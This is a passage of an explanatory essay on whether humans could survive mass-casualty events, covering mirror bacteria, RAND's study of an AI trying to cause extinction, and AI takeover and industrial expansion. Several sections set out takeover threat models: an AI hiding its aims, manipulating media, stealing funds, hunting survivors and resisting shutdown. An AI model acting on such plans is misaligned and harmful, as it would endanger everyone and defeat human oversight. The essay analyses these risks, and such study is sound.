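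Sceptics doubt that such an agent is possible, because a pathogen's traits limit one another. For example, a disease that quickly makes people very ill is easier to notice and contain. They also see little motive for a state to build a weapon that would kill its own citizens. The weapon would make a poor deterrent, because the state could hardly prove it had the weapon without helping other countries prepare for it. Far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it. In the United States, the death rate from infectious disease fell by about 90% during the twentieth century.

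The point about public health is persuasive, because a single country that kept the disease out would prevent extinction. The point about medicine is weaker, because medical progress took decades and an attack might leave only weeks. The conditions are also linked, since a pathogen that had overcome the usual biological limits would probably be harder to treat. How well societies cope with ordinary diseases is therefore a poor guide to the later conditions.

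A pandemic could also kill people indirectly, as in a published "wildfire" scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, in which outbreaks disrupt food, water, power and policing. But as in a famine after a nuclear war, the fewer people survived, the more stored food each would have, and weakened states would be less able to fight wars across the whole world. The attacker could also be an AI, the possibility RAND examined.

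### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The World Health Organization says in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that the ability to create one is probably at least a decade away. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and the warnings about mirror bacteria do not extend to research on these molecules as possible medicines.

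In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a receptor that fits one form of a molecule often does not fit its mirror image. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would keep multiplying. They cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies and resisted the breakdown that normally precedes some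 immune responses.

Plants and other animals would face the same problem. TSL, a plant research laboratory in England, compares plants' immune receptors to locks that a mirror-image key would not open. If major crops were susceptible, people could starve without being infected.

Outside the body, single-celled predators and viruses called phages normally keep bacterial numbers down. Phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues therefore think that mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, animals and plants to lethal infection. Two of the group's members write in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria in the environment could be a continuous source of infection. Each infection would give the bacteria new opportunities to spread.

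This is the difference from a pandemic. A survivor's risk has two parts:

**risk of infection = risk from other people + risk from the environment**

When a disease spreads only between people, isolation can reduce the risk of infection to almost zero. But a person who never met anyone could still catch mirror bacteria from soil, water or animals, and that risk would not shrink as the number of people fell.

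### Doubts about the danger

Critics question whether mirror bacteria would do well outdoors. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that they would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and survive poorly. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong form for them.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, agree that a shortage of usable food would slow the growth of mirror bacteria. But a bacterial population grows whenever births exceed deaths, so even slow-growing mirror bacteria could multiply if predators killed far fewer of them than ordinary bacteria. Nobody can measure that balance without a mirror bacterium to study. Mirror molecules do last well in nature, and researchers could still detect a piece of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, compared with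 a day for ordinary DNA. This is only indirect evidence about living bacteria, because drying or heat could still kill them.

Critics also doubt that mirror bacteria would be good at causing disease. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, the tools ordinary pathogens use against human cells would not work in mirror form, infections caught in hospitals might be the most likely problem, and it is unclear whether such infections would be a catastrophic threat. Cooper and Sweere accept that the pathogens' usual tools would probably fail, but reply that mirror bacteria could enter through ordinary breaks in the body's barriers and do harm simply by growing to large numbers.

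That reply depends on how badly the immune system would cope. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out that some ordinary bacteria already contain mirror-form amino acids, and that the body can make antibodies against them. They conclude that the immune system would not be completely defenceless, but they would not want to rely on the responses that still worked, and they think the risks of creating mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

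Cooper and Sweere use rare inherited disorders to suggest how serious the infections might be. Two disorders that each disable one important part of the immune system kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more than one part at once. The unaffected parts might compensate if the parts work in parallel, but if they work in sequence, one failure could stop the whole response. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher interviewed in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), thinks scientists should next test whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria. If most people could fight off the infection, the bacteria could remain in the environment forever without endangering humanity directly.

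### What scientific bodies concluded

Scientists agree more widely that nobody should create mirror life than on how dangerous it would be. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating it unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Ireland reported in February 2026 that there was still no sign of a moratorium, although the scientists who issued the warning did not believe that anyone was trying to create mirror bacteria.

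That same month, WHO concluded that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and threaten the food supply. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for the Secretary-General, similarly warns that mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity in some scenarios, and calls for clear international "red lines". SBS reported that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life research as one reason for setting the Doomsday Clock so close to midnight.

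Opinion was less settled at a workshop the US National Academies held in September 2025. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record a variety of views about the threat and one participant's judgement that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. They are not presented as a consensus.

These statements show that experts take the warning seriously, but they don't independently confirm the danger. WHO relies heavily on the *Science* article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has 11 of the article's authors on its advisory committee, requested the National Academies workshop, and Sweere works for the fund. Most of the evidence still comes from one analysis and the studies behind it.

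### Survival with a permanent hazard

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not predict human extinction or estimate how many people would survive, which could be many or very few.

Island refuges would probably be safe only for a time. Cooper and Sweere expect that animals, travellers and ocean currents could spread mirror bacteria as quickly as ordinary ones. Many arrivals might fail to establish themselves, but any that succeeded would be almost impossible to remove.

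Medicine could help for a time. Some existing antibiotics should still work, and scientists might be able to develop vaccines. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to help clear an infection, and the bacteria could become resistant. Survivors might also protect small areas with antimicrobial chemicals, but they would have to keep applying them. A shrinking population would find it increasingly hard to make these drugs, vaccines and chemicals.

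Even a permanent hazard would cause extinction only if it kept deaths above births. Human populations with large families have grown by about 3% a year. A surviving population that could otherwise grow that fast would withstand an extra 1 or 2% dying each year, but not 5%. Failed harvests and the loss of medical care would reduce how many extra deaths it could withstand. But some places might be too dry or cold for the bacteria to thrive, and people whose immune systems coped better would leave more descendants.

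Mirror bacteria would therefore be a persistent threat in the sense that matters for the argument about AI, although they would have no intelligence or aims. They could adapt through evolution, but they could not work out that a sealed shelter was keeping people alive and plan how to break into it, the way an AI that wanted the survivors dead might.

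## An AI that sets out to kill everyone: the RAND study and its critics

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could do it. They expected to find that it couldn't, but their results were more mixed. Their critics think they asked the wrong question.

### RAND's question and its answers

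The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that he and his colleagues thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but it would have to end in the death of every human, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

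The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether one would ever try. That question is easier to study, because researchers can estimate how far a weapon's effects would reach but cannot examine the aims of a system that does not exist yet. The team was also sceptical of numerical forecasts of the risk and doubted that they help policymakers.

The study examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and chemicals that heat the climate. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. Some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, as they would in a nuclear war between states.

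The findings on pathogens were less reassuring. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. In the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team wrote that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. An AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they knew about the disease.

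The team did not think ordinary global warming could cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But far more potent greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

The study therefore did not confirm its hypothesis. It is good evidence against one route to extinction, but it leaves a second unresolved, and by its analysis a third could work if someone managed to carry it out. In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

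He adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That claim covers only the three means the team examined, not deaths that are a by-product of an AI's industrial growth.

### Four requirements

From the three cases, the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need. An attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
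3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without human support.

A person could supply the aim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. On the first path, the attacker might also give the AI access to laboratories or factories. But human helpers cannot meet the fourth requirement, because humanity is not extinct while they are alive to run the machines.

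The more physical systems an AI could control, the fewer people it would need to persuade, and vice versa. RAND's team thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI. They warn that an adversary might one day be able to take control of millions of robots with a software update.

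There is already some evidence about the third requirement. Vermeer writes that developers are trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed systems with the capacity for scheming and deception. Scheming and deception are weaker evidence about the first requirement, since a system might deceive its developers or exceed its permissions merely to finish a task. Loss of control is also a much broader category than takeover, and could include a system that somebody shuts down a week later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

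The fourth requirement matters most for the fate of survivors, because an AI would still have to act against them after many of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. According to the RAND study, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that killed most of humanity at the start would have fewer people left to find, but it might also destroy the infrastructure it needed to find them.

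The requirement that the AI survive without human maintainers is less convincing for the potent greenhouse gases, which persist for so long that the heat could go on killing people long after the AI had stopped working. The Sociable's account of this scenario lists three minimum capabilities, and this is not one of them, although the study's general list applies to all the scenarios. An AI has to keep running until the last death only if the persistent threat is the AI itself, rather than something it has already released.

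### The reply that control comes first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, argues that RAND examined the wrong obstacle. Those who seize power rarely do it by killing all their future subjects. They show enough strength, and weaken their opponents enough, that the rest give in. An AI could take control the same way and decide later what to do with the people it ruled.

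The Observatory thinks an AI might not need much force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs through social and traditional media until many of them did not resist. The Observatory also doubts that an AI would have to wait for capable robots, since it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do the physical work.

If this is right, most of RAND's obstacles become easier to overcome. Isolated communities are a serious problem for an attacker who has to finish quickly, but they would be less of a problem for an AI that was already in control and had no deadline or enemies. It would no longer have to hide its actions from anyone able to stop it. After the takeover, it could also have people build the robots and power stations it would need to eventually manage without them. RAND's four requirements would still apply, but the AI would not have to meet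 all of them before it acted.

The Observatory does agree with RAND that studying what an AI could do is more useful than studying what it would want. It reasons that an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous whether it was misaligned or obeyed someone with bad intentions.

### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Observatory's main historical example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It says that 1,150 people died, after which all nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered because they considered further resistance meaningless. The share of the population killed was:

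**1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%**

The same share of today's world population would be about one million people.

This calculation leaves out the rest of the invasion. The bombing came on the fifth day, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. Including 2,000 soldiers raises the share killed to about 0.035%, or nearly three million people in today's world population. That is still a tiny fraction, so the example does show that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination.

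The Dutch surrender in 1940 doesn't show that conquest is usually so easy. The Dutch faced a much stronger army that was already inside their country, and after bombing Rotterdam, Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht. An AI would need an equally convincing way to enforce its demands. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people in the same war, roughly one in seven, and never surrendered. An AI would have to overcome every major power, including several with nuclear weapons, and some might fight on as the Soviet Union did.

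Most Dutch people could also expect to survive the surrender. People who knew that their conqueror meant to kill everyone would have little reason to give up. An AI that relied on surrender would therefore have to hide its aim, perhaps for years after taking power.

The occupation that followed better supports the other half of the Observatory's argument, that control makes killing easier. The occupiers controlled population records, police and railways, and they deported and murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Thousands of others survived in hiding until Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945, but after a worldwide AI takeover, no outside army would be left to stop the search for survivors.

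### Limited scope and unnamed means

One reader of the Observatory's article replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might kill everyone, and that the Observatory changed the subject by bringing in loss of control. Another reader accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman AI, but pointed out that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools. If RAND's three means were too few, this reader argued, the critics should have named another that would work.

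The point about scope is a fair defence of the study, which states clearly what it examined, but a weaker defence of Vermeer's broader conclusion that an AI would find it very hard to "get rid of us all". The team gave no reason why a future AI would use only the methods it examined. The team also acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, which could kill people who would have survived any one of them.

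In response to the demand for a mechanism, a defender of the article wrote that a ruler could order one part of a population to kill another, or get a few people to make weapons under a false pretext. Historical genocides show that this does not take advanced technology. An AI with permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

This answer is persuasive if the AI's control is complete. But the defender defines control as the power to do whatever one wants to a population, so by definition an AI with control could kill everyone. Human rulers have always had less power than that. Some of their subjects escape or hide, and subordinates sometimes refuse orders. They would have strong reason to refuse if they learned that they would die too.

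The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could win control, how complete that control would be and how long it would last. RAND did not try to settle these questions. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. RAND's estimates remain useful for the narrower case of an AI that tries to kill everyone without first winning control.

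### An AI that attacks too early

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers this plausible within five to ten years. She later debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee). There she says that AI systems would seem to need to be self-sufficient before they could drive humanity fully extinct.

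A simple model shows why. Suppose that an AI kills 99% of humanity, which leaves 80 million people, and that its machines then hunt the survivors. The AI can repair some of the machines, but over time it loses more than it replaces. If h is the yearly rate at which the machines kill survivors at the start, and d is the yearly rate at which the AI loses machines, then after t years:

**killing rate = h × e^(−d × t)**

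The killing slows down as the machines fail. If births would otherwise make the population grow at a yearly rate g, the survivors' numbers start to rise once the killing rate drops below g. That happens after:

**ln(h ÷ g) ÷ d years**

The table uses an initial killing rate of 50% a year and a growth rate of 2% a year. Both rates are continuous, so at 50% a year the machines would kill about 39% of a group in twelve months if none of the machines failed.

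| Net loss of machines per year | When survivors start to increase | Fewest survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | after 16 years | 10 million |
| 10% | after 32 years | 1.3 million |
| 5% | after 64 years | 20,000 |
| 2% | never | none after about 78 years |
| 0% | never | none after about 38 years |

If the AI loses 20% of its machines every year, ten million people survive the hunt. At 5%, the population falls to 20,000, within the range where Rodriguez guessed extinction becomes more likely than not. At 2%, nobody survives. An AI could cause extinction without being perfectly self-sufficient, as long as its machines wore out slowly compared with the speed of the killing.

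All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out things that could help either side. It assumes the last thousand people are as easy to find as the first million, although they would probably be scattered and well hidden. It also assumes the survivors do not sabotage the machines or cut their power. On the other hand, the AI might have stored spare machines, or might keep a few technicians alive until it no longer needed them.

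An AI that planned carefully would not attack so early. It could wait until it no longer needed people, and if it had already won control, it would lose little by waiting. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them only temporarily if the AI values its own survival, and more reliably if it misjudges how much it still needs them. Even an AI that didn't care about surviving would have to last until everyone was dead, unless it had left another persistent threat behind.

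### How soon machines could do without people

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when machines will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening. Both accept that machines are not self-sufficient yet.

A self-sufficient AI would need machines to mine, run power stations and factories, and carry out repairs, as well as to make computer chips. Cotra says that manufacturers are already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots are not very useful yet. She thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee is more concerned with their bodies. Human hands contain many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades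 and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week would not be economical.

Vermeer and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that many problems remain before general-purpose AI models for robots become practical, but they find it plausible that somebody could create a generally capable robot in the near future.

Even good robots would take time to build in large numbers. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or more affordable robots. Cotra asks whether one should extrapolate once production is clearly doubling every year. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output each year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. This calculation assumes that no robots wear out, which is the problem Lee considers hardest to predict.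 His example is Waymo, whose driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago but took much longer than expected to become reliable enough.

Knowledge could be another bottleneck. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the skill exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI systems on this work while the workers are still there. More capable systems might also learn it by trial and error. The incentive is weaker for the thousands of less profitable products that chip factories and power stations depend on, which is why her forecast relies heavily on general-purpose robots. She also thinks AI systems might invent a different technology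 that makes such robots unnecessary.

Survivors' prospects depend heavily on how many people an AI would still need. Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who would do the odd jobs robots could not. Lee thinks the number would be much higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be there. He expects AI systems could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

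During such a period, an AI could rule the world and still have a practical reason not to kill everyone. If Lee's figure is right, the AI would need thousands of times as many people as the smallest viable population. Cotra's figure of a few thousand is close to some estimates of that minimum.

### An attempt stopped midway

People might also stop an AI before it kills everyone. To study how governments might respond, RAND ran exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons.

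RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, faster ways to analyse AI systems, and a plan, prepared in advance, for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Their pessimism came partly from the scenario, because its designers had decided how far the agents would spread.

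Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three emergency measures against an AI that had spread worldwide: shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports his finding that none is reliable and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

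Another RAND paper is more optimistic about protecting infrastructure in advance, even against an AI far more intelligent than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* responds that succeeding at this would be extremely valuable. Such defences would also protect against a state, company or criminal that used an obedient AI to seize power. Methods for making AI obey its developers cannot provide that protection.

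Humanity could survive even if people disabled the AI late or after enormous loss of life. If they disabled it after it had killed 99% of humanity, 80 million people would be left, and the main cause of the deaths would be gone. Their situation would resemble the aftermath of a nuclear war or a pandemic, unless the AI had released something harmful that persisted or some of its copies had survived.

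The survivors would still have to restore food, water and power. Vermeer and colleagues warn that people trained to repair infrastructure might be scarce if robots had taken over much of that work before the attack. Using more robots could therefore make an AI less dependent on people, while also leaving people less able to manage without the robots.

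## An AI that takes over and builds: how survivors could lose their habitat

Survivors could also die out without anyone hunting them. An AI that had taken over the world might ignore them, yet build over their land or heat the planet until they could no longer live on it. This is the strongest version of the argument because it applies even if the AI does not aim to kill anyone, and because hiding would not help.

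### Death as a side effect

AISafety.info makes this version of the argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, in response to forecasters who thought people in remote places would survive a takeover because they would pose no threat, so an AI might not bother to attack them. It argues that these people would still face the side effects of whatever the AI did next.

The argument starts with a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, that controls the world and can't be challenged. It expands its factories, power plants and computing exponentially, doubling them much faster than human economies have doubled. Unlike a nuclear war or a pandemic, this growth would slow only when the solar system's matter and energy ran short. Long before then, people would lose what they need to live.

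AISafety.info lists several ways an AI could destroy the survivors' habitat. The AI might cover the Earth's surface with infrastructure and scorch it with waste heat, or cool it to near absolute zero because computing is more efficient in the cold. It might capture all the Sun's energy, or take the planets apart for raw materials. Some of these outcomes exclude each other, but any one would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and a planet rebuilt for other purposes would probably fall outside it.

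Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*), they suggest that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the Earth's matter into probes bound for other stars. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to die "as a side effect" when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources for its own ends.

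They compare the survivors to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people like them and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. People destroy chimpanzees' habitat to get land and wood. The comparison shows that indifference can endanger a species, but not that it always leads to extinction. Chimpanzees still exist, partly because some people protect them.

### How fast industry could grow

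In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He then assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. This gives the fastest rate at which factories and machines could reproduce themselves.

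After allowing for the cost of robots, poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, Binder estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years. If the economy consumed some of its output, doubling would take about 1.2 to 2.2 years.

Later in the series, Binder looks for faster methods that industry uses now or has used before. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so it would do better to build cheap machines that wear out quickly. It would also need no offices or driver's cabs. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

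Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure of about a year for the first doublings. It suggests that doubling could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The note describes itself as rough, and the comparison with animals is weak evidence. Fruit flies show that physics allows complex things to reproduce quickly, but they do not have to make steel or computer chips.

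Growth would probably be slower at the start. Today's economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to expand at the maximum rate, and Binder thinks the shift to heavy industry would take several years. A destructive takeover would delay growth further. If it left only a tenth of the world's industry working, that industry would have to double 3.3 times to return to its original size.

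### How much heat people could bear

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how this heat would affect an Earth-like planet if energy use kept growing.

People use about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 when averaged over the whole globe, day and night. The Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre. Over the planet's 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 120,000 terawatts, so people use about one six-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

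To reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, industry would have to use 60 times as much energy as today, which takes about six doublings. To reach 10%, it would have to use 600 times as much, which takes between nine and ten doublings.

A planet that receives more heat warms up until it radiates the extra heat into space. Because this radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, Balbi and Lingam's formula is:

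**warming = 288 × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]**

Here x is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins (about 15°C). Waste heat of 1% would warm the planet by 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by 7°C.

These figures are too low, because the formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C. At that ratio, waste heat of 1% would cause nearly 2°C of warming, and 10% would cause about 18°C. The 18°C figure is very uncertain, because it applies the ratio far beyond the range of warming that scientists have studied closely.

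The table converts the doublings into years.

| Doubling time of energy use | Time to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth a year, the average of the industrial era) | 210 years | 320 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 9 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 9 months |

Temperatures would lag behind the heat because oceans warm slowly. Extra heat equal to 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs could at first warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by roughly 2°C a year. If the heat doubled every year, the lag would delay the worst temperatures by some years.

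Balbi and Lingam consider three warming thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people, and with warming of about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its oceans to space. Without feedbacks, industry would reach these thresholds after about nine, ten and twelve doublings.

People might survive near the poles or on high ground well beyond 12°C of warming. But it takes only two doublings to go from the heat that makes large areas uninhabitable to the heat that threatens the oceans, so if the heat doubled every year, those refuges would last only about two years longer. More efficient machines would also delay the outcome only slightly. If the AI's machines gave off a tenth as much heat for the same output, they would reach each threshold 3.3 doublings later.

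Boiling the oceans would take far more energy. Doing it within a year would require roughly 1,000 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, or between 22 and 23 doublings of today's energy use. The argument doesn't depend on the oceans boiling, because everyone would be dead long before then.

### Solar power would take the land instead

The heat calculation assumes the energy comes from fuels such as uranium, or hydrogen for fusion. Solar power would heat the planet less, because most of the sunlight falling on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's simplest case, with perfectly black panels, each watt of captured sunlight adds only 0.3 watts of heat.

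But solar panels need land. In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates that panels producing 6,000 terawatts would cover all the land on Earth. That is 300 times today's energy use, or a little more than eight doublings. A solar-powered AI would therefore run out of land about one doubling before a fuel-powered AI's energy use reached 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Binder considers solar the best power source for very fast growth. Building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust oil reserves, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Solar panels designed to last only one year could be very light, and he estimates that a solar grid and the factories that build it could double in ten days to a month. This estimate considers only energy, and he thinks robots and chips might take longer. Still, it suggests that in the fastest version of the expansion,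 people would lose their fields to solar panels before they felt much of the heat.

Survivors might also have little warning. If the area covered by panels doubled every year, seven-eighths of the land would still be free three years before panels covered all of it. Survivors on a remote coast might see nothing of the AI's industry until two or three years before it reached them. An AI could put panels in deserts first, or float them at sea, but each of these would give survivors only one or two more doublings.

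### How long scattered groups could last

Before the AI needed all the land, survivors might die out more gradually, as one group lost its water supply to a mine and another had a bad harvest on polluted soil. The formula for independent groups gave each group a fixed chance of dying out, but a group's overall chance of dying out rises with each year the danger continues.

Suppose that N groups survive the takeover, that each fails at a rate h per year, and that nobody founds new ones. After t years:

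**expected number of groups = N × e^(−h × t)**

The expected number falls below one after **ln(N) ÷ h** years. The failure rates in this table are illustrative, because nobody can measure them.

| Failure rate per year | 800 groups | 8,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 668 years | 899 years |
| 5% | 134 years | 180 years |
| 20% | 33 years | 45 years |

At a failure rate of 5% a year, starting with ten times as many groups adds only 46 years. The last group might survive longer than the table shows, because if the groups fail independently, there is still about a 63% chance that at least one remains when the expected number reaches one. For 800 groups at a 5% failure rate, the chance of extinction would reach 99% after about 226 years.

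Founding new groups would prolong survival more than starting with a larger number of groups. If 5% of groups failed each year and survivors founded new ones at 3% a year, 800 groups would last 334 years instead of 134. At 6%, the number of groups would grow by 1% a year and humanity would recover.

These rates assume that the danger stays constant. An AI whose industry kept growing would become more dangerous, since it would take the places where new groups could settle. If industry's energy use doubled every year and 5% of groups failed each year, around 500 of the 800 groups would still exist after nine years, when that energy use would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight. Rising heat or loss of land would then kill them, even if they had been coping well.

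"Soon" can therefore mean anything from about a decade after the takeover to several centuries. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years, even if many survivors live out their lives and raise children before humanity dies out.

### If control is incomplete

AISafety.info says its conclusion depends on assumptions. People might never build a superintelligence, or they might make it share their values, keep it under control, or stop a takeover partway through. The AI might also care slightly about people, or keep them alive as part of a deal.

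Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the finding gives little assurance about later systems.

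The AI also has to keep control for longer than in a quick attack. Solar fields, power lines and mines are spread over large areas and hard to guard. If survivors could sabotage them faster than the AI repaired them, they could stop the expansion. That seems possible in the first years, when industry is small and people may still have weapons, but it would become harder each time the AI's industry doubled.

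The survivors would not necessarily be safe if several AIs shared power. Redwood Research notes that if even some of the AIs wanted rapid industrial growth, it would happen unless the AIs coordinated to prevent it or the others fought those that wanted it. A war between AIs might destroy enough industry to delay the expansion, but it could also kill many of the remaining people.

### Whether the AI would want to grow

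In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would probably have many different goals, and that a single goal without a limit would give it a use for every remaining resource, even if its other goals could be satisfied. They accept that some desires have a limit. People want enough oxygen, for example, but don't stockpile canisters of it.

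They say this applies even to an AI that only wants to paint one car red. It could always spend more energy making sure the car was red, or building defences against anyone who might repaint it. An AI that cared about lasting security might gather resources in case hostile aliens arrived millions of years from now.

This reasoning is strongest for an AI that pursues each goal as far as possible, however small the gain. People often pass up small gains that are too much trouble to pursue, and an AI might do the same. Redwood Research thinks AIs might not want to expand fast, because they don't care about it or because they dislike change. It doubts this would make much difference, since the AIs' other activities could still kill people as a side effect.

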